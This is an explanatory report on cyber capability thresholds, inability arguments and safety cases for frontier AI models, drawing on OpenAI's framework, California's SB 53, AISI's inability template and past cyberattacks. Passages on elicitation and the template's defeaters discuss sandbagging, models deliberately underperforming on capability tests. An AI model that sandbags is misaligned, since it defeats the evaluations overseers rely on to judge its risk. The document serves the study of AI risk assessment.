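# Cyber inability arguments and cyber capability thresholds for frontier AI models

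## What a cyber threshold is and how inability is argued

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of skill at attacking computer systems at which an AI developer has committed to add safeguards or restrict who may use its model. The developer can argue that a model below the threshold is safe because it is not capable enough to cause severe harm. Once the model reaches the threshold, the developer must instead show that its safeguards work.

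### Frontier models and safety frameworks

The thresholds apply to frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose systems at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones. On its own, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a program, usually called a scaffold, that carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. The model then writes the next command, and the loop can run for hours without anyone approving each step. This matters for cyber risk because an agent can try to break into a server rather than only explain how to do it.

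A safety framework is a developer's policy for finding and managing severe risks across all its frontier models. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for stopping a model's development.

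OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fair example of the mechanism. It concerns "severe harm", a bar that OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds:

- **High.** The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It may do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model.
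- **Critical.** With no human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets from nothing more than a stated goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too, and in the 2025 text it undertook to halt further development until it had specified what those would be.

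OpenAI sets pass marks for automated tests in advance, but no single score determines whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff weighs the results with other evidence before making a recommendation to the company's leadership.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that many cyber capabilities are dual-use. Firms therefore have to weigh the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers. A developer that trained such a capability out of its model would take it from defenders as well.

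### Safety cases, inability and safeguards

A framework covers a whole company, while a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system's risk is acceptable in a stated context. The British nuclear industry first adopted the method formally in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation, rail and defence have since taken it up. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their example objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people below one in ten million. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

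This requires a developer to do more than report that it followed its own framework. The developer must also explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough, which means defending where the threshold is set. Critics in older industries have complained that safety cases give false assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede there is little empirical evidence that they work.

The simplest argument a safety case can contain is that the system cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. Suppose testers take a model that no longer refuses requests, give it good tools, and ask it to break into a practice server with a well-documented flaw, and it fails every time. The developer then argues that a model that cannot do this cannot help anyone break into a power company.

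An inability argument depends heavily on the inference that a model that fails at easy tasks cannot do hard ones. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, defends this inference in *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which says that a system that cannot do the easiest risky things is very likely unable to do harder ones. That is reasonable, but "easy" here means easy for people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI's testers report that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that people find hard.

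A safeguard argument starts from the opposite admission. The model can write the attack code, but the developer has trained it to refuse, screens requests and answers with a second program, and bans accounts that keep trying. The question is then how much effort it takes to get round all this. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out one way to answer it:

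1. A hired team of attackers tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how many each member gets answered for the hours spent.
2. The developer combines that record with estimates of how long a novice would persist, and of how likely the novice is to succeed after a given time.
3. From the resulting risk the developer subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the model. The difference must stay below a stated limit.

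Safeguard arguments still rely partly on inability, though. Clymer and colleagues need a separate claim that their hypothetical assistant poses no risk in the relevant class except by helping novices along one particular route. For all other risks in that class, the developer is still arguing that the model is not capable enough.

*Safety Cases* (2024) orders safety arguments from inability to control measures, then trustworthiness (the system could do harm but reliably behaves well), and finally deference to credible AI advisers. Developers move to later arguments as their systems grow more powerful, and cyber thresholds mark the first move, from inability to control measures.

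### How an attack proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so they have had zero days to do so. A hardened target is a system whose owners maintain strong defences by installing updates promptly, limiting what each account can access, and watching for intruders.

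Attackers usually need several steps to get what they want. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the stages from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: reconnaissance, identifying vulnerabilities, developing the attack, executing it, maintaining access, and carrying out the objective. For example, a gang that wants to extort money from a hospital learns what systems the hospital runs and finds one that has missed an update. It obtains or writes an exploit and uses it to gain access to a single machine, probably an unimportant one. It then sets up a way back in, works across the network towards the patient records, locks them, and demands payment.

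This sequence is the attack chain, and an attack can fail at any stage. A stage whose difficulty or cost limits how many attacks succeed is a bottleneck. Even modest help from a model at a bottleneck could let many more attacks succeed, while speeding up any other stage has little effect.

### Three ways a model can add to the risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. It comes in different forms, and a threshold written for one form may not cover another.

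A model can let a novice do what used to take skill. Unskilled attackers have long relied on code written by more skilled programmers, and could not exploit even a known flaw without it. An agent can now write and run such code on request, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) of the research institute RAND point out in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

It can also make an expert faster. A specialist might study a program for flaws in a day instead of a week. Some evidence suggests that skilled people gain most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reported on a three-day competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably and less skilled ones did worse. The competition was not a controlled trial, so the teams with agents may have differed in other ways.

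Finally, a model can let attackers run more operations than they could staff with people. A gang with five competent members can attack only a handful of networks at once. If it uses agents, the number is limited by its computing budget instead, and the attacks don't need to be any more sophisticated. OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about this increase in scale.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm results. Help to novices should show up mainly in the number of attackers, and help with scaling attacks should show up mainly in how often they attack. Speeding up experts could raise both how often they attack and how often they succeed.

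### Three kinds of test

Most of the evidence about cyber capability comes from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises that a person or model solves by finding a hidden string in a target system. CTFs are cheap to run, and a computer can mark them. AISI grades the difficulty of its own CTFs from technical non-expert to expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. However, a CTF is a proxy task that tests a skill in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring as reasons the institute began building harder tests.

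A cyber range is an emulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. One of AISI's ranges simulates a company network and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish this range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Some newer tests use real software and hardware with no planted flaws, as the security firm Irregular describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

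Neither kind of test measures how much a model helps a person, so researchers also run trials in which some participants have access to a model and others do not. In Meta's trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 31 security experts and 31 novices worked for an hour with a search engine and then for another hour with both the search engine and a model. Because everyone had the model second, it is hard to separate the model's effect from the effect of practice, even though the challenges differed.

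Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models. On the easiest attack chain, access raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants. Across the three chains, the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones.

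That result is weak evidence for an inability argument, which has to hold with the models' safeguards off. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on. The result was also soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance, for less than $20 in all. This second study came out four weeks after RAND published the human trial on 28 May 2026.

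### Why elicitation matters

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability with tools, prompts or further training. Inability arguments depend on elicitation more than any other argument does, because their evidence is that the model failed. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, or because evaluators gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

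AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied how many tokens (the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes) a model could use on each task. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite were solved only with a budget of ten million tokens or more, and no model completed the 32-step range with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete four times out of five. For the best models, that figure rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. A developer testing at the lower budget could honestly have reported that its model was far less capable than it would be for an attacker with more money.

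OpenAI responds by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds, and still treats the result as a lower bound. Buhl and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, such as a year's expected improvement in scaffolds and prompting, and writing a new safety case once progress has used it up. Neither approach fully deals with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI accepts that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test scores approach the threshold, which makes the argument most convincing for models that caused little concern in the first place.

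### From November 2024 to September 2026

AISI published its template for a cyber inability argument, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, on 14 November 2024. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, though it expected this to change soon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating.

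## Past cyberattacks as a measure of severe harm

### Why a threshold needs a level of harm

A developer making an inability argument has to specify what the model is unable to do. "Cause harm" is too broad, since even a model that can only write a convincing scam email helps with some crime. The developer therefore chooses a level of harm, then works out which attacks could do that much damage, what skills they take, and how to test a model for those skills.

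Past attacks are a starting point for measuring severe harm because someone has usually estimated their cost. They also leave a record of who was responsible, how the attackers got in and what stopped them from doing more damage. OpenAI used past incidents to identify three skills to watch for. Past attacks can also provide the loss figure that is multiplied by the chance of an attack to calculate expected harm.

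### The harm levels in force

In April 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or "hundreds of billions of dollars ...". It deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of September 2025, sets a far lower level. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than ..." or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on a short list. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves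 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the cyber item on that list as a cyberattack without "meaningful human oversight".

These numbers were partly negotiated. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives a casualty figure of 100 people and the same $1 billion figure. The state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

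OpenAI now works with two levels of harm because it has to comply with SB 53. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. The framework's second cyber tier largely repeats the wording of High, and its third repeats the wording of Critical. This similarity suggests that the harm level did little to determine the thresholds, since one would expect a harm level hundreds of times lower to call for a lower capability threshold.

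Elon Musk's company xAI (2025) also used figures in August 2025, setting its level at more than a hundred deaths, or damages above $1 billion, from weapons of mass destruction or "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure". The cyber section of the framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June gives no figure and refers only to "significant disruption to computing systems and infrastructure".

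### Six attacks and their costs

NotPetya is still the most expensive cyberattack. In June 2017 the Russian military released this data-destroying malware through the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. It caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas, according to a White House statement reported by Insurance Journal (2018). A White House estimate puts the total at $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk lost $300 million.

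NotPetya took considerable skill. The attackers had to compromise a software supplier, and they combined password theft with an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The damage was limited because NotPetya spread inside company networks rather than across the open internet, so it mostly hit organisations with some connection to Ukraine. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine itself.

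WannaCry had spread a month earlier with the help of the same leaked exploit. It locked about 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom for each, and the US government later blamed North Korea. The attackers needed much less skill because the NSA had already done the hardest part, developing the exploit. Microsoft had released a fix two months before, but many organisations had not installed it. Loss estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The attack faltered at the execution stage because the malware checked for a certain web address before running. A British researcher registered that address and unknowingly stopped most of the attack.

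The criminal gangs that attacked Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare each got in with a stolen password for a remote login that did not require a second proof of identity. Colonial carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide locked some of its business computers. Colonial shut down the pipeline for five days as a precaution, though it found no sign that the gang had reached the systems that run it. It paid a $4.4 million ransom, and the US government recovered about half. There is no agreed estimate of the cost of the fuel shortages that followed.

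Change Healthcare processes a large share of American medical claims. After the gang ALPHV attacked it in February 2024, its owner, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in ransom and reported a total cost of about $3.1 billion for the year. That total excludes the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. UnitedHealth kept the malware from spreading by disconnecting Change from its customers, but this also stopped the payments.

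In August 2025 an attack halted production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for several weeks. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links it to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose collective of hackers who often get in by impersonating employees. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion ($2.55 billion). The attackers targeted only one company, but its suppliers and dealers depended on it, and NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) counts more than 5,000 affected organisations. The speed of recovery did more to limit the loss than any difficulty the attackers faced. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* reported the Centre's warning that the cost would rise if production took longer to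 return to normal.

The biggest theft came on 29 October 2026, when attackers took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). Binance first said that someone had taken over an engineer's laptop and used it to submit withdrawals (Roberts, 2026, *The $6.3 billion Binance hack*). If so, the attackers found it harder to keep the money than to take it. Cryptocurrency companies froze $2.7 billion, and a court let the US government seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*). The thieves were already working around this bottleneck by pledging stolen coins as collateral for a loan in another currency and moving funds in thousands of apparently automated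 transactions.

### Which attacks would count as severe

The table compares the size of each loss with the harm levels. It sets aside, for now, whether an AI model was involved.

| Attack | Loss estimate | SB 53: over $1 billion in property | xAI, August 2025: over $1 billion, critical infrastructure | OpenAI, April 2025: hundreds of billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Yes | Probably | No |
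| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of millions to $4 billion | On high estimates | On high estimates | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom; wider cost unsettled | No | Not on known losses | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion to its owner | Depends on "property" | Probably | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.55 billion | Depends on "property" | No | No |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion, of which $2.7 billion frozen | Yes | Probably not | No |

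None of the six attacks comes close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. Even if "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, that is twenty times the damage NotPetya caused. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that all malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. None of the six has an established death toll near 50, let alone in the thousands.

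Past cyberattacks have caused losses of $1 billion, but the wording of SB 53 matters as much as the number. Jaguar Land Rover mainly lost production, and much of Change Healthcare's cost was lost business and recovery expenses. A court might not count either as property damage or loss. Binance is a simpler case because the thieves took something its customers owned. The xAI column has a similar wording problem, since "cyberterrorist" may not cover a military operation or a gang that wants money.

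None of these attacks would qualify under the full text of SB 53, which requires a frontier model to have contributed materially and to have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a gang repeated the Binance theft with an AI agent that it supervised throughout, the loss would be far above $1 billion, but based on Goodwin's summary, the theft would still seem to fall outside the cyber item.

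Most attacks are much too small to reach any of these levels. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize estimated that an attack in October 2026 would reduce its sales by €200 million to €250 million (Kovacs, 2026, *Grocery Giant Ahold Delhaize Estimates Financial Toll of October Cyberattack*). IBM (2026), which sells security services, put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, and at about $6 million when the attackers used AI.

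### How well past attacks work as a measure

The loss estimates are rough. Washington Free Beacon's *White House* reported that NotPetya cost companies more than $1.2 billion in 2018, about an eighth of the White House figure. Early reports of the Binance theft ranged from $2 billion to $8 billion. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, explained that one widely used total was too high because it included coins that their issuers had already frozen and valued others at prices the thief could never get. White estimated that the attacker still controlled between $1.5 billion and $3 billion.

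Estimates for a single attack differ by at most a factor of ten, which is much less than the factor of at least two hundred between the harm levels of SB 53 and OpenAI. Among the attacks in the table with a usable total, only WannaCry has estimates both above and below $1 billion.

The size of a loss is also a poor guide to the skill an attack required, which is a bigger problem for anyone setting a capability threshold. NotPetya needed a capable state team, but the gang that attacked Change Healthcare got in with a stolen password, then had to move through the network and lock the right systems. A developer could therefore show that its model cannot find zero-days without ruling out a repeat of that $3 billion attack. A threshold based on losses of this size would have to cover fairly ordinary skills, and many models would reach it early.

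The largest losses also depended heavily on factors that no capability test measures. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine and did great damage elsewhere because it spread indiscriminately. The damage from the Jaguar Land Rover attack depended on how many other firms relied on the carmaker. States were behind NotPetya and, according to the US government, WannaCry and the Binance theft. Those states already have skilled hackers, so their past attacks are weak evidence of what a model would add.

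OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by taking into account who could cause the same harm. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not have achieved it with 2021 tools at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. A second NotPetya launched by five criminals using a chatbot would meet this test, but one launched by the Russian military might not. Under this approach, the developer uses the past attack to measure the size of the harm, and then has to work out how many more people could cause it.

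An attack by AI might not resemble any of these cases. At IBM's average of $6 million per breach, about 33,000 AI-enabled breaches would cost $200 billion, even if none of them made the news. OpenAI's definition could cover that total because it does not require a single incident, whereas SB 53 does. So far, the evidence points to more attacks of the same kinds. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports experts' view that AI was making familiar techniques cheaper and quicker to use but had not created a new class of intrusion. The experts also warned that the records are too incomplete to show how much attacks have increased overall.

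The reply to these objections is that some benchmark is better than none. Otherwise, a developer can call any model safe by imagining a worse catastrophe than the model could cause. Past attacks also let outsiders ask whether the model could do what the attackers of Change Healthcare did, and at which stage it would fail. These are good reasons to use past attacks at the $1 billion level, where there are several to learn from, but they are much weaker at OpenAI's level, which no known attack has reached. OpenAI's framework reserves Critical for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", so a developer has to argue from imagined attacks for that threshold.

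## The UK AI Safety Institute's cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a cyber inability argument that handles familiar and unprecedented attacks separately, because past attacks can guide a developer only where the next attack would resemble an old one. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at AISI. When it came out in November 2024, developers were already relying on low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities, but they mostly did not explain why a low score meant that a model was safe. The template wrote out the missing steps so that a critic could identify which one was wrong.

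### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which lays out a safety case as a tree. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help an attacker find flaws in software". Evidence directly supports a claim, and may be a test result, an expert's opinion or an independent review. An argument here is only the link between a claim and the claims or evidence beneath it. Claims near the top of the tree are too vague to test, so the template breaks them down into claims specific enough for evidence to settle.

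Most of the links are decompositions or substitutions. A decomposition splits a claim into parts that together make up the whole. For example, a developer who wants to show that a model poses no cyber risk can list the ways it might pose one and rule out each. A substitution replaces a claim that can't be checked with a similar one that can, so "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed this set of vulnerability-finding exercises".

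Both kinds of link rest on assumptions, which the template includes as side-claims. A decomposition fails if the list has a gap, and a substitution fails if the exercises are unlike the real activity. Including the side-claims matters because a developer can report every test result accurately and still be wrong about the model. The tree also includes defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite its evidence.

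### From a safety claim to a test score

The tree starts from the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. They also leave it to others to decide how much risk the model's benefits would justify.

The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel. Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders understand and already see in use. Novel attacks would use methods nobody knows yet, which some future AI capability might make possible. Because the two categories are defined as opposites, they cover every attack.

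Developers can't test a model on an attack that nobody can describe, so for novel attacks the template instead calls for evidence that the developer is watching for them, will revise the safety case if one appears, and has a working procedure for taking the model offline. This half of the case isn't really an inability argument, since it depends on the developer reacting in time.

The conventional half splits further into risk models, each combining a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. Harm vectors include writing malware, exploiting vulnerabilities and sending deceptive messages tailored to the recipient. Targets are either well-defended critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems, or "soft targets", the paper's term for all other targets.

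The template ranks threat actors in seven tiers, from a disgruntled worker with no technical skill to a state that spends up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Its worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or engineer who knows little or nothing about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same resources but also one to three years of professional experience. This tier includes less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals.

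The developer claims that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the apprentice's level at finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The template therefore counts an improvement as uplift only if it moves someone up at least one whole tier, so a non-expert who becomes a better hacker but remains below apprentice level has received no uplift.

The template then substitutes a measurable claim for this one. The developer gives the model two sets of CTFs, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The tasks in the first set range from locating a known flaw from a short description to finding complex flaws that existing tools miss. The developer must show that success on these CTFs predicts success against real infrastructure, and must set a pass mark. Ideally, it would also have technical non-experts and apprentices attempt the same tasks with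 only internet search, and use their scores to interpret the model's.

The developer also chooses whether to let the model work alone, have a person supervise it and give hints, or run an experiment in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues use supervised tests in their example. They argue that a study of people chatting with a model is not enough, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent more capable than the attacker.

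The lowest claim in the branch is that the model "did not score higher than the Cybersecurity Apprentice baseline". The test result and a second review of that result support this claim. The developer must also show that it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and the effort required depends on the threat actor. Good prompts may be enough for an amateur, but for a state, evaluators should add tools, a scaffold and fine-tuning (further training on examples of solved tasks), and continue until more effort brings little improvement.

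The wording of the two claims doesn't quite match. A model that scores exactly as well as an apprentice satisfies the bottom claim, because it has not scored higher than the baseline. But it could presumably bring a technical non-expert up to the apprentice's level, which the claim further up rules out. A developer using the template would need to require a score clearly below the baseline.

### Whether failure at easy attacks rules out hard ones

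There are far too many combinations of actor, method and target to test them all, so the template relies instead on an inference from easy tasks to hard ones. A developer tests at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities. If the AI system fails these tests, "another area of high concern" is unlikely.

It is hard to say which risk models are easiest, but the worked example is probably not among them. There is a less skilled tier below the technical non-expert, and most soft targets should be easier to attack than a power company. There are also easier ways in than exploiting software flaws. The gangs that attacked Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare logged in with stolen passwords. A model could fail every vulnerability test and still help with such attacks, so a developer would need a separate risk model, with its own tests, for stolen credentials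 and impersonation.

AISI's test results support the reasoning for very weak models, which failed nearly all the easier tasks and all the hardest ones. In late 2023, models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI later reported that no model completed an expert-level task until April 2025.

The same results support the argument much less once a model passes some of the easy tasks. During 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, the kind that typically requires a person with more than ten years' experience. The best models were still failing half of the apprentice-level tasks. A model can stay below the template's pass mark, which is an apprentice's score, while solving many tasks, and such a model isn't failing at the easiest attacks in the sense the argument requires.

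A model might also help experts before it helps novices. Suppose a model examines a program and suggests ten possible flaws, nine of them wrong. An expert can rule those out within an hour and exploit the tenth, while a novice can't tell which one is real. The model would do badly if tested alone, because it can't finish the job. A supervised test would reveal some of the model's usefulness, but only if the supervisor is skilled enough to recognise the good suggestion. The competition in which experienced teams gained from AI agents and weaker ones did worse suggests that this problem arises in practice.

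The template's reasoning is weakest when AI lets an attacker carry out more attacks without becoming more skilled. An apprentice who runs twenty copies of an apprentice-level agent can attack many more networks, but this counts as no uplift under the template because the apprentice has not moved up a tier. Running many agents has become cheap. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. The $1,000 that the template allows an apprentice would pay for 21 such attempts.

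A model that can't run an attack from start to finish can't run many of them either, but it can still help attackers carry out a single stage at scale. For example, it can write thousands of convincing scam emails without being able to exploit anything. A developer therefore couldn't use the template alone to show that a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, which is largely about scale. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks as well as more skilled ones.

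### The doubts the authors list

Some of the defeaters concern the people who run the tests. Evaluators at a company that wants to release its model have a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. The paper suggests that outsiders check the choice of tasks, or that the company follow an external standard. It also warns that combined scores can mislead, because abilities interact. A model with mediocre scores for both finding and exploiting flaws might do better at a real attack than either score suggests.

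The human baselines are another weak point because study volunteers don't have a criminal's motives or constraints, so their scores may not represent what real attackers can do. If the apprentice baseline is too high, a dangerous model will pass. Experts can instead estimate how a given attacker would perform, but that replaces a flawed measurement with an opinion. The paper concedes that the shortage of reliable data on how much models help people makes the whole safety case less credible.

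Attackers may also draw more capability from a model than the evaluators did. A state could train it further on a private database of vulnerabilities that the developer has never seen, and other attackers could keep quiet about improvements they have found. To allow for this, the template sets the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement after release would not make the model dangerous.

It is hard to say how low the threshold would have to be, because the improvements can be large. In one case, AISI spent two weeks refining a model's tools and instructions, which raised its success rate by nearly ten percentage points. Larger token budgets can improve results further. AISI found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators usually allow, and its study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau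 as budgets grew. A margin that allowed for all this might put the threshold so low that few useful models would pass.

The 2024 template describes then-current models as very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. It proposes fine-tuning as a check, on the grounds that a model couldn't keep hiding an ability while being trained to use it unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped. A developer can look for such a jump by tracking how abilities grow across a family of models. Fine-tuning can still fail to reveal an ability if the training examples are poor or teach a method that doesn't suit the model.

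AISI's findings by late 2025 gave more reason to take this defeater seriously. AISI had confirmed that models, including downloadable ones several generations old, could sandbag subtly when told to, though it had not caught any model doing so unprompted. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task than on small models.

The template covers novel attacks least thoroughly. It acknowledges that such an attack could do its damage before anyone noticed, and that a company would be very reluctant to withdraw a profitable model. It says a full safety case should address both problems but does not work out how. The procedure for taking a model offline is no help with a downloadable model, since the developer can neither monitor nor recall the copies.

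The paper acknowledges two other gaps in the template. The template doesn't cover a model that attacks systems of its own accord, with no human attacker, which the paper describes as speculative. The template also treats every claim as either true or false, although a developer will be more confident in some than in others. The paper suggests giving each claim a probability and working out what follows for the conclusion.

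### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett, Fox and four colleagues on a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They applied Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby created for safety cases in general, to the template. The developer first builds the best argument it can, then searches for defeaters and tries to resolve them, and then decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. An argument is given a probability only if it survives this process.

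The method also includes ways to measure how much a piece of evidence adds. The simplest is to subtract the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence from its probability afterwards:

P(C | E) − P(C)

If reviewers are 95% sure that a small model can't hack anything, and 97% sure after it fails a test, the test has raised their confidence by only 2 percentage points. A change from 50% to 90% would be a rise of 40 points. A high final probability may therefore come mostly from what reviewers believed before the test, which is a particular risk for inability arguments about models that nobody was worried about.

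For their main calculation, Barrett and colleagues expanded a small part of the template's case on novel attacks. In their example, a developer claims it can detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. That claim depends on the three claims in the table below, each of which has a side-claim about its evidence. For example, a successful shutdown drill counts as evidence only if it resembled a real emergency. The seventh element is a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay, which they gave a probability of 0.8. All the values are invented for illustration.

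| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine these numbers. If the elements are independent, one can multiply them all:

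0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The other way is to add up the doubts, the amounts by which each element falls short of 1, and subtract the total from 1. This gives a lower limit on confidence whether or not the elements are independent. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is negative and the paper rounds it up to zero.

They then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each element to have 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven are equally certain, multiplying the probabilities gives p⁷ = 0.95 and adding up the doubts gives 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is about 99.3% either way. With fifty elements, it would be 99.9%. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure that executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

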